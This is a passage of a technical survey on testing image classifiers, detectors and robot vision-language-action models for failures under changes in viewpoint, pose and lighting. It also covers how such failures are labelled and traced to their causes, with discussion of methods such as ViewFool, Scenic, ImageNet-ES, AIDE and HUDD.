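Here R(v) is the rendered image, f is the classifier, y is the correct class and L is the loss. E is the average over viewpoints drawn from p. The entropy H(p) = −E[log p(v)] measures how widely the distribution is spread, and λ sets its weight.

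The entropy term favors a whole region of bad viewpoints. Without it, the best distribution would shrink to a single point, because the average loss can never exceed the maximum. A single point is of little use in practice because no one can place a real camera there exactly, and the failure may come from a flaw in the radiance field that the real object lacks. Doubling the spread of one parameter adds about 0.69 to the entropy of a Gaussian, so with λ = 0.01 the search accepts the wider region if the average loss drops by less than 0.007.

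Dong and colleagues tested ViewFool on 100 synthetic objects. They allowed a full horizontal turn, limited the other two angles and let the camera shift slightly. Each of the 100 updates used 50 viewpoints, or 5,000 images per object in total, compared with the grid's million. The results for ResNet-50 show the effect of λ. The failure rate is the share of images the network misclassified, known in the literature on attacks as the attack success rate.

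| λ | Spread in horizontal angle | Failure rate across the distribution | Failure rate at its centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6° | 92% | 96% |
| 0.01 | 21.6° | 89% | 98% |
| 1 | 23.9° | 77% | 92% |

With λ = 0.01, the region became almost five times as wide in this angle, while its failure rate dropped by only three percentage points. On images made from the original 3D models instead of the radiance fields, the central viewpoint caused failures for 91 of the 100 objects, compared with 87 with λ = 0. The difference is small but in the direction expected from the argument about rendering flaws.

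ViewFool also repeated the search for eight real objects, using radiance fields built from phone photographs. Each object was then filmed from around the chosen viewpoint. ResNet-50 misclassified at least 81% of the frames for seven objects and none for the eighth, an orange. An orange looks much the same from every side, which may be why changing the viewpoint did not fool the network.

### Separate failure regions

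A classifier may fail on a chair seen from directly above or from behind, yet recognise it from everywhere in between. A single Gaussian over viewpoints represents these failures poorly, because it either covers one region and misses the other, or covers both but yields mostly samples that cause no failure. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) found several such regions for one object when they mapped the loss of ResNet-50 against two camera angles in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*.

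Their method, GMVFool, replaces the single Gaussian with a mixture of K Gaussians, each with its own mean, spread and weight. The objective stays the same. In each round, the software performs four steps:

1. It picks a Gaussian at random for each draw, with probabilities given by the weights, and draws a viewpoint from it.
2. It renders the images and records the classifier's loss on each.
3. It updates the mean, spread and weight of each Gaussian using the draws that came from it.
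4. It rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

The table compares the methods on two networks, ResNet-50 and the newer Swin-B. The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative, and only the differences matter.

| Search | Failure rate, ResNet-50 | Entropy, ResNet-50 | Failure rate, Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random viewpoints | 64.1% | not given | 19.9% |
| ViewFool | 91.5% | −10.1 | 73.9% |
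| GMVFool, K = 1 | 92.1% | −10.2 | 74.0% |
| GMVFool, K = 5 | 91.6% | −0.7 | 70.2% |

The mixture hardly changed the failure rate for ResNet-50 and lowered it a little for Swin-B, but it found more varied viewpoints, as its much higher entropy shows. Ruan and colleagues wanted that variety because they planned to train classifiers on these viewpoints, a procedure they call viewpoint-invariant adversarial training.

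*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the same work, recommends a small K for finding the worst case and a larger one for training. The researchers used 15 for training. If an object has fewer failure regions than Gaussians, the extra Gaussians overlap or fade, so K is only an upper limit. The paper reports that ViewFool took eight hours per object on one graphics processor, while GMVFool took three minutes. Much of the speedup probably comes from GMVFool's faster kind of radiance field.

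The random figure of 64% is an average over all random viewpoints, so it does not measure how often random search would find at least one failure. If every object failed at 64% of random viewpoints, five draws would include a failure more than 99% of the time. Even at Swin-B's 20%, 21 draws would do so. Random search therefore takes little compute and is usually sufficient for finding a single failure in these classifiers. An optimised search is worth the extra compute when failures are rare, or when the tester wants to know where they cluster.

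### Keeping the scenes plausible

All these methods can return nonsensical scenes if the condition space contains them. Fremont and colleagues give the example of 12 cars placed at random, some of which face sideways or overlap. A search for high losses would tend to select such scenes, because the model was trained on nothing like them.

Scenic is a programming language for describing plausible scenes. A program defines a probability distribution, and each run draws a scene from it for a simulator to render. A short program for a badly parked car could be:

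```
ego = Car
spot = OrientedPoint on visible curb
Car left of spot by 0.4, facing Range(5, 15) deg relative to roadDirection
```

The first line puts the camera car at a random place on a road, facing along it. The second picks a random visible point on the kerb. The third parks another car 0.4 metres from that point, turned 5 to 15 degrees away from the road's direction. The engineer never states the coordinates, because Scenic calculates them from the map and the width of the car model.

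By default, Scenic rejects any scene in which objects overlap, leave the map or lie outside the camera car's view. Engineers can add requirements that must always hold, or that need to hold only with a stated probability, such as in half of all scenes. Scenic mainly describes geometry, but a program can also vary any setting that the simulator exposes, which may include the weather or the time of day. For moving scenes, a program can specify how objects behave, such as having a car follow its lane and brake when an obstacle comes within five metres.

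A tester can write one such program per condition, for example good or bad weather, to get a separate score for each. A single broad program can instead cover everything the system should handle, and VerifAI can search it for violations. After a failure, the tester can write down that exact scene and use the command "mutate" to randomly vary the position and direction of its objects. Fremont and colleagues also used Scenic to retrain a car detector and to study an aircraft navigation system from Boeing.

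The language doesn't guarantee realistic scenes. Also, an engineer who never thinks of a person crouching beside a car won't write a program that produces that scene.

### Searching with image generators and language models

A simulator can render only objects that someone has modelled, whereas an image generator needs only a sentence, such as "a cyclist lit from behind on a wet road", and a language model can write hundreds of these. *GHOST* (2025) notes that images made from prompts alone can reveal general failures but may miss weaknesses peculiar to the tested model, because that model's answers don't influence the images. *GHOST* uses a diffusion model to produce images that make a multimodal model (a language model that also accepts images) report things that are not there.

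Using feedback from the tested model can take a lot of computation. *GHOST* describes an earlier method that kept the tested model, the diffusion model and an object detector in the same optimisation. This took so much computation that the method had to use a simplified generator that produces each image in a single step.

Feedback can also be text. In *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), one model receives an image, a question, the correct answer and the tested model's answer. It describes which visual details might have influenced the tested model, then devises new examples and writes a detailed prompt for each. A generator makes the images from these prompts. A further step grades every example from 1 to 3, partly on whether the image contains all the context needed for the answer. The model's explanation of a failure, like any label for a failure's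 cause, is a guess until a controlled test confirms it.

Generated images bring their own errors. If the generator omits a cyclist that the prompt asked for, an automatic search wrongly records a failure by the vision model. *FineGRAIN* (2025) therefore relied on people to check every image from five generators by hand. It divides the mistakes of text-to-image models into 27 kinds, with 25 to 30 prompts written to provoke each kind.

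A prompt also can't place the sun at exactly 10 degrees, or reliably keep the street identical while the light changes. These searches are useful for suggesting conditions that an engineer had not considered. The engineer can then recreate a suspicious condition in a renderer and measure its effect on the model.

### Failure rate and worst case

A search can estimate a model's failure rate or look for its worst case. The failure rate is the share of images on which the model fails when the settings occur as often as they do in use. The worst case is the setting, or group of settings, with the highest loss, however rarely it occurs. ViewFool and GMVFool approximate the worst case with a region of high-loss viewpoints.

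A model can fail far more often on viewpoints chosen by a search than on random ones. In Dong and colleagues' work, ResNet-50 misclassified about 19% of the images used to build the radiance fields, which showed the objects from many viewpoints above the ground. It misclassified 54% of images from random viewpoints across the whole search range, and 89% to 92% of those that ViewFool selected. None of these figures is the failure rate in use, which depends on how often a real camera would see the objects from each angle.

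An engineer needs the failure rate to decide whether to release a detector, to judge whether a new version is better, and to predict how many failures to expect in a year. Random draws from realistic conditions estimate this rate directly, but failures from an optimised search do not, because the search picks settings that make the detector fail. However, a detector that always fails in a condition found in one image out of 10,000 loses only 0.01 percentage points of its average score.

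That same condition may still kill someone, and the average would hide it. The worst case helps an engineer decide which images to add to the training data, where to forbid using the system, and whether the car needs a second kind of sensor. The worst case alone is a poor basis for comparing models. GMVFool with one Gaussian found a region where Swin-B failed 74% of the time, not very far below ResNet-50's 92%, but over random viewpoints Swin-B failed less than a third as often as ResNet-50.

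A tester who knows the probability of each setting, both in use and in the search, can use the search results to estimate the failure rate in use. Each failure is weighted by the setting's probability in use divided by its probability in the search. Suppose a stretch of dusk makes up 0.1% of driving but half of 1,000 search draws, and the model fails on 300 of those 500 images. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so dusk adds 300 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.06 percentage points, to the estimated failure rate. The estimate is valid only if the search had some chance of drawing every condition that occurs in use. For example, a search that has narrowed to dusk alone provides no information about the failure rate at noon.

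## Which weaknesses have these tests revealed?

Image classifiers do much worse when an object appears at an unusual angle, and robot controllers do much worse when their camera has moved. Changes in lighting have usually hurt performance less, although a classifier can fail almost completely on a badly exposed photograph. The effect of lighting has shrunk as models and training sets have grown, but moving the camera still greatly reduced performance in tests from October 2026.

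### Unusual poses

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested the image classifier Inception-v3 on renderings of 30 detailed 3D models of objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light. The paper cites a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot did not recognise a white truck against a bright sky. Inception-v3 could recognise rendered objects from ordinary views, naming 83% of them correctly. It had scored 77% on photographs from ImageNet, the collection of 1.2 million labelled images it learned from. The researchers then placed each object at random positions and rotations. For the median object, the classifier was right in only 3.09% of these poses.

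That figure does not measure how often a car's vision system would fail, because the random poses included upside-down buses and objects far from the camera. Most of the correct answers came from objects close to the camera. A second experiment started from poses that the classifier got right and changed one setting at a time. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically between 8 and 10 degrees, depending on the axis. Many of these starting poses were already odd, so the classifier might tolerate a larger rotation of a bus seen from the front.

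The researchers also tried three brightness levels, which changed the accuracy for the median object by at most 2.3 percentage points. This is weak evidence that lighting changes are harmless, because accuracy was only 3% and could barely fall further.

Alcorn and colleagues then trained the older network AlexNet on the ImageNet photographs together with misclassified poses of the 30 objects, and tested it on new random poses.

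| Objects in the test | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 objects used in training | 99.7% | 6.7% |
| Seven held-out objects | 99.8% | 89.2% |

Retraining almost eliminated the errors on the 30 objects used in training but barely reduced them on new objects. The training set had only one 3D model per class, so the network could learn what one particular bus looks like from below without learning anything about other buses. Testing only on the original 30 objects would have made the problem look solved.

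*Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a much larger collection of 3D objects, repeated the test with 12 random orientations per object. Models were far more likely to recognise an object from at least one of the 12 orientations than from a single random one. Part of this gap arises simply because the models had 12 chances instead of one.

Models showed a similar weakness on photographs of real objects. ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues introduced in 2019, contains 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, reports that recognition models did about 40–45% worse on it than on ImageNet. But ObjectNet's photographs differ from ImageNet's in several ways at once. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) lists contrast, rotation, scale and how much of the object is hidden, and adds that the scenes often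 contain several objects.

The objection in the reanalysis was that classifiers had received whole cluttered scenes instead of the single labelled object. According to *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021), Borji found that isolating the object removed a large part of the drop in accuracy. So although these classifiers fail on ObjectNet's ordinary photographs, viewpoint can explain only some of those failures. ObjectNet's licence also forbids using the images to tune a model, so developers can test on them but can't retrain on them.

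### Failures in familiar conditions

Networks can make many errors even when their training data cover every view in the test, including those that photographers rarely take, such as a bus from below. For *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) rendered about half a million images of objects in 11 categories, drawing the camera and light settings evenly from fixed ranges. The test images came from the same ranges. The convolutional network ResNet18 scored only 75%, and a vision transformer (ViT), a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, scored 58%.

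The team then started from correctly classified images and used an evolution strategy to search nearby settings within the training ranges. The table gives the share of images for which the search found an error and the average size of the change as a percentage of the permitted range.

| Network | Errors found by moving the camera | Average change | Errors found by changing the light | Average change |
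|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 71% | 1.8% | 42% | 6.5% |
| Network designed to ignore sideways shifts | 53% | 2.2% | 25% | 6.7% |
| ViT | 85% | 1.3% | 65% | 4.6% |

These networks were weak to begin with. If a model gets a quarter or more of all images wrong, a search will often find an error close to a correct answer. The percentages would probably be lower for a more accurate model.

Where the errors occur matters more for retraining. Madan and colleagues found no clear pattern in the camera and light settings of the misclassified images, but ViewFool and GMVFool found whole regions of bad viewpoints. The training data may explain the difference, because the networks tested in ViewFool and GMVFool had learned from photographs, which rarely show objects from some views. Once the training data covers those views, the remaining failures may be scattered and hard to attribute to a cause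 such as "seen from above".

Madan and colleagues also tried adding failures to the training data, but only in a toy problem where each example was a list of 100 numbers, not an image. They added 20,000 failures to 100,000 ordinary examples, and the search still found an error near every correctly classified point.

### Pose, background, size and the colour of light

To compare different kinds of change on the same objects, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, rendered 50 objects in each of 54 categories against photographic backgrounds. They took 11 networks already trained on large image collections and taught them the categories with every object in one standard setting, once by training only the final layer and once by fine-tuning all the weights. After each kind of training, they tested the networks on new objects,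 changing one factor at a time. The losses below are in percentage points, averaged over the 11 networks.

| | Final layer only | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the standard setting | 72.3% | 82.7% |
| Loss when the pose changes | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| Loss when the background changes | 26.2 | 22.1 |
| Loss when the size changes | 22.7 | 20.2 |
| Loss when the position changes | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Loss when the colour of the light changes | 2.1 | 3.2 |
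| Average loss | 19.8 | 20.4 |

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that changes in light colour and object position reduce accuracy only slightly because simple changes to pixels can imitate them, whereas a change of pose requires turning the object in three dimensions. Training routines commonly include such pixel changes. The only aspect of lighting the experiment varied was colour, so it doesn't measure the effect of deep shadow, glare or darkness.

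They also conclude that fine-tuning makes models less robust, but their figures support this mainly for changes in pose. The increase in the average loss of accuracy comes from one network, MAE, which had learned by filling in hidden parts of images. With only its final layer trained, MAE recognised just 21% of the objects in the standard setting, so it had little accuracy to lose. Without MAE, fine-tuning reduces the average loss from 21.0 to 19.4 points. For changes in pose, fine-tuning increased the loss in nine of the other ten networks. The fine-tuned networks were still right slightly more often on changed poses (about 33% against 30%), because they had started from a higher accuracy.

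A further experiment showed that retraining on a narrow set of failures can do harm. The team varied one factor during training, but only for half of the categories. After fine-tuning, the networks scored 50 points lower on average on the other half. The drop was just as large when the factor was the colour of the light, which had lowered scores by only 3 points when no category varied. The networks may have learned to treat an unusual colour as a sign of the varied categories. An engineer who adds dusk images of pedestrians but not of cyclists could cause the same kind of regression.

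Within categories, the losses for position and light colour similarly rose to nearly 40 points when only 5% of the training objects varied. They were low again once about half of the objects varied.

### Exposure and a real camera

Renderings leave out the camera's response to light, so for *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built a dark room with a screen, two ceiling lamps and a camera. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on the screen and photographed each one many times, with the lamps on or off and at different exposure settings. The resulting collection, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images. The last column shows accuracy at the best manual settings.

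| Model | Parameters | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Best manual settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 86.3% | 32.2% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 million | 87.6% | 41.1% | 83.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 million | 88.1% | 51.4% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP-b | 87 million | 94.3% | 66.3% | 92.7% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 632 million | 94.7% | 79.1% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-b | 90 million | 93.6% | 74.5% | 92.2% |
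| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | 94.7% | 84.3% | 94.2% |

The drop under automatic exposure is the clearest case of an old weakness shrinking with scale. ResNet-50 lost 54 points, while DINOv2-g lost 10. Of the two OpenCLIP models, which were trained on the same two billion captioned images, the smaller lost 28 points and the larger lost 16. Size doesn't explain every difference, though, since EfficientNet-B0 did ten points better than ResNet-152 with a twelfth of the parameters.

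Switching the lamps off had little effect, changing accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points with automatic exposure. A screen produces its own light, so ImageNet-ES mainly tests exposure, and Baek and colleagues acknowledge that printed pictures or real objects would be more realistic. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) added a second collection, ImageNet-ES Diverse, with 192,000 photographs of objects that don't emit light. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), these objects are printed pictures, photographed under six kinds of lighting.

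Much of the loss in accuracy was avoidable without retraining. With the best manual camera settings, ResNet-50 recovered nearly all of its accuracy, although Baek and colleagues chose those settings using the test results, which makes them look better than they would on new images. Automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that look good to people, which are not always the ones a classifier handles best. At the worst settings, ResNet-50 was right about 5% of the time, but some images taken at those settings had lost the details needed to recognise anything.

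Baek and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50 with different kinds of augmentation. Adding heavy digital distortions to basic colour changes raised its score on a standard set of digitally corrupted images from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered its ImageNet-ES score from 50.4% to 49.1%. In a separate comparison, replacing half of the ordinary training images with photographs from the dark room raised the ImageNet-ES score from 49.6% to 55.8%. Those photographs were taken with the same screen and camera as the test images, so the gain may be smaller with other equipment.

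### Vision-language models

Many current systems use a vision-language model, which learns from images paired with text and can recognise categories that nobody trained it on specifically. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, audited 22 of these models in April 2026. Their tests used three kinds of difficult image:

- pictures containing misleading text, such as a cat with a label reading "dog"
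- ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs chosen because ResNet-50 got them wrong
- generated pictures of animals, made from prompts that a search had tuned to cause errors

CLIP, an influential early model of this type, scored 38% on the generated animals, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten categories. The newer SigLIP2 did best overall. Versions of CLIP trained to resist pixel-level adversarial noise were less robust than ordinary CLIP in most of the tests, so protection against that noise didn't help with natural difficulties.

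The audit provides little evidence about light or viewpoint in particular. Some of the generated scenes were foggy, but the prompts changed the weather, the animal's posture and other details together.

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) showed people and models the same synthetic objects in normal and rotated poses, without a background. Half of the rotated images had been chosen because they fooled one network, so the other half gives a fairer comparison. On those, people were right almost every time, and the best network trained only for vision scored 82%. Most vision-language models also did worse than people, but Google's Gemini did not. Gemini's result suggests that large multimodal models can overcome the weakness. However, developers have replaced the tested models several times since early 2024, so the test can't show how today's models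 handle unusual viewpoints. It also didn't cover low light.

### Robots with a moved camera

More recent tests cover vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm. The best of these models complete more than 95% of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one of seven factors at a time, including the position of the external camera, the light, the background and the arm's starting pose. Across ten models, moving the camera reduced the success rate by 62 percentage points on average, and changing the light reduced it by 30.

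Other teams have since tested newer models in the same way, without extra training. The June 2026 row comes from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), and the two October 2026 rows come from *RoboSeed* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026). All figures are success rates.

| Model | Tested | Standard tasks | Camera moved | Light changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
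| OpenVLA | 2025 | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| UniVLA | 2025 | 95.2% | 4.3% | 59.1% |
| π0 | 2025 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% |
| π0-fast | 2025 | 85.5% | 66.4% | 73.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, external camera only | 2025 | 95.3% | 16.8% | 68.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, with wrist camera | 2025 | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% |
| w²VLA | June 2026 | 88.6% | 9.8% | 87.0% |
| ABot-M0 | October 2026 | 96.8% | 65.7% | 94.9% |
| ΔWAM | October 2026 | 98.2% | 60.9% | 86.8% |

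The models from 2026 lost between 2 and 11 points when the light changed, while OpenVLA lost 72. *StarVLA-α* (2026) also reports consistent results under changed light for a model trained only on the standard tasks. The three newer models still lost between 31 and 79 points when the camera moved. The best competitor in the *ΔWAM* comparison reached about 76%, so the problem has shrunk for some designs but remains large.

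A second camera, on the robot's wrist, partly explains why the models resist changes in light. Fei and colleagues replaced the external camera's picture with a black frame and left the wrist camera working. Three of the models still completed between 43% and 67% of the tasks. When both pictures were black, success fell almost to zero. The wrist camera is close to the object, so its picture changes less with the light. It also makes the viewpoint test easier, because the test moves only the external camera.

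When the camera moves, a classifier should still give a bus the same label, but a robot arm must reach to the same place even though the cup it is reaching for may have shifted from the middle of the picture to the left. Fei and colleagues found that success dropped sharply when they moved the target object, while adding distracting objects had little effect on several models. They infer that the models had memorised where things usually are.

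Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, found that a small correction can restore much of the lost performance. Their base model, π0.5, completed 48.5% of tasks from new camera positions and 96.2% under changed light. They gave it one demonstration per task in the new conditions and adjusted about 4,000 numbers that rescale and shift its visual features, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Success from the new positions rose to 87.1%. A larger adjustment, using 4.7 million numbers inside the image-processing part, raised it to 90.8%. Evidently the model could still do the tasks but failed to process the unfamiliar view correctly. The correction requires a demonstration from the new camera position, so it wouldn't help a robot whose camera gets knocked out of place during work.

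### Comparing and combining the factors

Pose and viewpoint caused the largest losses in most of these comparisons, but the ranking depends on how much each tester varied each factor. A 20-degree rotation and a redder lamp have no common unit of measurement. *RoboSeed* gives a similar warning about its own results, since the categories differ in difficulty. ResNet-50's accuracy fell nearly as low with extreme exposure settings as Inception-v3's did with random poses. The useful comparison for a particular product covers the range of each factor that will occur where its camera is used.

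Two changes together can do more damage than their separate effects suggest. Fei and colleagues define a measure for this. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with no change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Their measure, the covariance of the two changes among successful runs, simplifies to

Δ = (s₁₁ · s₀₀ − s₁₀ · s₀₁) / (s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁)²

Δ is zero when the second change lowers the success rate by the same fraction whether or not the first is present. Suppose a robot succeeds 95% of the time normally, 60% with a moved camera and 80% in changed light. If the two changes don't interact, it should succeed in 0.60 × 0.80 / 0.95, or about 51%, of runs with both. A lower rate makes Δ negative, which means the combination is harder than the separate effects predict.

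The car detector that Jain and colleagues tested shows such an effect. Shifting or rotating the cars alone barely lowered its average precision. The same calculation predicts 98.0% for both changes together, but the measured score was 82%. The comparison is rough because average precision isn't a success rate. Both changes were also geometric, so the result doesn't show whether dusk and a new camera angle interact in the same way.

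A model's score under standard conditions only loosely predicts how it will perform when the lighting or viewpoint changes. In Baek and colleagues' results, classifiers that scored higher on the original pictures generally did better under automatic exposure, but OpenCLIP-h and DINOv2-g differed by five points under automatic exposure despite identical scores on the originals. The robot results vary much more. Six of the ten models that Fei and colleagues tested scored between 94% and 98% on the standard tasks, but their success rates with a moved camera ranged from 4% to 60%. The model that did best with the moved camera, π0-fast, had the third-lowest standard score, so a developer choosing by that score would have rejected it.

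## How are failures labelled and traced to a cause?

The model learns from a failure's ground-truth label, and engineers use the cause label to decide which images to gather next. A badly drawn bounding box trains the detector to make mistakes, and a wrong cause label may lead an engineer to spend a week photographing scenes at dusk when the detector was actually failing on dark coats.

### Where the correct answers come from

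Rendered images come with their ground-truth labels. Dreossi and colleagues' generator makes road scenes by pasting pictures of cars onto pictures of roads. For each road, a user marks the area where a car may stand and sets the car's size at the nearest and farthest points. The software works out the sizes in between, so it can compute the bounding box of every car it adds. An altered photograph keeps the labels of the original if the change leaves the objects intact and in place.

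A new photograph taken at dusk has no existing labels to reuse, so people usually have to draw the boxes. Later video frames can help them. A car at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres in two seconds, so a pedestrian who is a grey smudge 56 metres ahead will then appear twice as tall and probably be lit by the headlights. Labelling software can find the person in the later frame and trace the box back through the earlier ones. Carmakers can apply this method to recordings from their customers' cars. The detector in the car can't use it, because it has to detect the pedestrian before the later frames exist.

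A second sensor can also supply the correct label. Lidar measures distances with its own laser pulses, so it works in the dark, and software can project the points that fall on a person into the camera image to obtain a box. But both sensors must record at the same moment. Suppose the lidar is a tenth of a second late and a person 10 metres away walks across the view at 1.5 metres per second. The person moves 15 centimetres in that time, which shifts the box by 15 pixels if the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If the box is 50 pixels wide, the intersection over union of the projected box and the true one is 35/65, or 0.54, barely above the usual threshold of 0.5.

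Large general-purpose models can label images too, but they make many mistakes. *LABELING COPILOT* (Ganguly, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) combined labels from several of these models by merging overlapping boxes and voting. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, the models proposed an average of 14.2 boxes per image, compared with 7.4 real objects. The final labels had a mean average precision of 37.1%, so people would need to check them before using them as ground truth.

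Voting works best when the models make different mistakes. If three models each independently miss 20% of the pedestrians at dusk, a majority vote misses about 10%, but if all three miss the same pedestrians, the vote still misses 20%.

### AIDE

Liang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, automated most of the loop for driving, including the labels. Their system, an "automatic data engine", looks for kinds of object that a detector has never learned. For a detector that doesn't know motorcycles, it would work as follows:

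1. **Find the issue.** A vision-language model describes road images in words. The software compares the objects in each description with the detector's list of categories and finds that "motorcycle" is missing.
2. **Gather images.** The software searches a large pool of unlabelled road images for those that match the word.
3. **Label and retrain.** An open-vocabulary detector, which accepts any category name as input, draws boxes around the motorcycles. The original detector then trains on these automatic labels, known as pseudo-labels.
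4. **Verify.** A language model writes descriptions of varied scenes with motorcycles, and people check the retrained detector's output on such scenes. Where it is wrong, they can draw the correct boxes for another round of training.

People therefore label very few images, and those few can have little effect on training. In its supplement, *AIDE* adds 10, 20 or 30 human-labelled images and reports that simply mixing them with the many pseudo-labelled ones causes problems. If training draws evenly from 20 human-labelled and 1,980 pseudo-labelled images, only 1% of the images drawn have a human label. Drawing the human-labelled images more often would give the corrections more influence.

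*Mcity Data Engine* (2025), which presents a competing open-source system, criticises two of these steps. It argues that comparing descriptions with known categories can miss issues because the descriptions aren't expressive enough, and that open-vocabulary detectors don't produce high-quality individual boxes. AIDE has a more basic limit for lighting and viewpoint, because it looks for missing categories. A detector that has a pedestrian category but misses pedestrians at dusk has no category missing. To find that weakness, an engineer would have to change the first step to record the light and the camera angle and compare them with the detector's errors.

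### Wrong labels in failure sets

A failure set contains a much higher share of wrong labels than the images it came from. Suppose 1% of the labels on 10,000 test images are wrong, and the model is right on 98% of images, whether or not they are labelled correctly. The model fails on 198 of the 9,900 correctly labelled images. Nearly all of the 100 wrongly labelled images also look like failures, because the model usually gives the right answer and the label contradicts it. About 100 of some 300 apparent failures therefore come from wrong labels.

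The share rises as the model improves:

| Model's accuracy | Real failures | Wrong labels | Share of apparent failures caused by labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 990 | 100 | 9% |
| 98% | 198 | 100 | 34% |
| 99.5% | 50 | 100 | 67% |

An engineer who repeats the loop without checking the labels will thus train on a worse set each time.

Annotation errors and detection errors are not independent, because the annotator and the detector can overlook the same dim figure. The label and the output then agree, and the image never enters the set of apparent failures. Checking that set can't reveal such cases, so the tester also has to recheck a random sample of the images that the model seemed to get right.

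A second annotator, who sees neither the first label nor the model's answer, can catch most of the false failures by relabelling only the apparent failures. In the example with 98% accuracy, that means about 300 images instead of 10,000. If the second annotator also mislabels 1% of images, this check will expose about 99 of the 100 wrong labels and cast doubt on about two of the real failures. A third annotator can settle the disagreements. For difficult images, a larger group can vote, and a narrow vote may mean the image has no clear answer.

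Some images confuse people as well as models. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed machine-learning practitioners, one of whom accepted some errors because the pictures were confusing even for humans. An "undecidable" label keeps such images out of the retraining set and stops them from counting against the model. The tester should still report how many there are. Otherwise a new version of the model could appear to improve merely because annotators labelled more of the dark images undecidable.

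### Error tables

With the correct answers in place, the engineer can look for causes. Dreossi and colleagues collect the failures in an error table, which has a row for each failure and a column for each condition. Their illustration includes these entries, with position and distance on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Car | Surroundings | Brightness | Sideways position | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
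| Toyota | Tunnel | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| BMW | Forest | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Toyota | Forest | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Principal component analysis of the numerical columns finds the direction along which the failures are most spread out and gives each condition a weight in that direction. In a table of 500 failures, the sideways position of the first car had a weight of 0.74, brightness 0.45 and contrast 0.44.

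These weights are easy to misread, because a condition that causes the failures can get a small weight. Suppose a detector fails only when the brightness is near 0.4, wherever the car is. The failures then have similar brightness but many positions, so position gets a weight near 1 and brightness, the cause, gets a weight near 0. Dreossi and colleagues interpret the weights in both ways. They first conclude that the detector is sensitive to the conditions with large weights. In a later experiment, position has the largest weight, 0.77, but they conclude that the detector is more sensitive to changes such as brightness than to the cars' positions. Comparing the failures with the successes would help show which interpretation is right. If the successes are spread out in the same way, the weights reflect how the tester chose the settings rather than anything about the model.

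For columns that hold categories, they count which combinations occur together most often. One combination appeared 13 times among the 500 failures: a forest road with a white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera. They take this as evidence that the model does not detect white cars driving away on forest roads, but they don't report how often the combination appeared among all the images. Suppose the 500 failures came from 10,000 images, a failure rate of 5%. The combination's failure rate would be average if 260 of those images showed it, but 50% if only 26 did. With so many possible combinations, some will also recur by chance.

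The tables helped find more failures. When Dreossi and colleagues limited the search to conditions that recurred in the table, they found 329 failures in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random sampling. However, Halton sampling found 287 without using the table. This is puzzling because Halton and random sampling cover the same condition space and should find failures at about the same rate. The size of the table's advantage is therefore uncertain.

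They also retrained the detector with 250 images chosen from the table. On a mixed test set of failures, precision rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and recall from 0.76 to 0.88, about the same as with 750 randomly found failures. Choosing images from the table may have little to do with why fewer were needed, though, because in another of their experiments about 255 randomly found failures also did as well as 750.

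### Grouping failures by heatmap

Real photographs don't come with a list of settings. HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs, or deep neural networks) therefore groups failures by which parts of the network influenced the answer. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, tested it on six networks, four of them from systems that a car supplier was developing to monitor drivers. It works in five steps:

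1. For each failure, the software traces the answer back through the network's layers and gives every neuron a relevance score. If a neuron with a score of 6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two earlier neurons, those neurons get 4 and 2. The scores in one layer form a heatmap.
2. The software computes the distance between every pair of heatmaps, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their scores.
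3. It starts with each image in its own group and repeatedly merges similar groups. It then settles on the number of groups beyond which further splitting would make them hardly more uniform.
4. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer that produces the most uniform groups.
5. An engineer looks at a few images from each group and names a likely cause.

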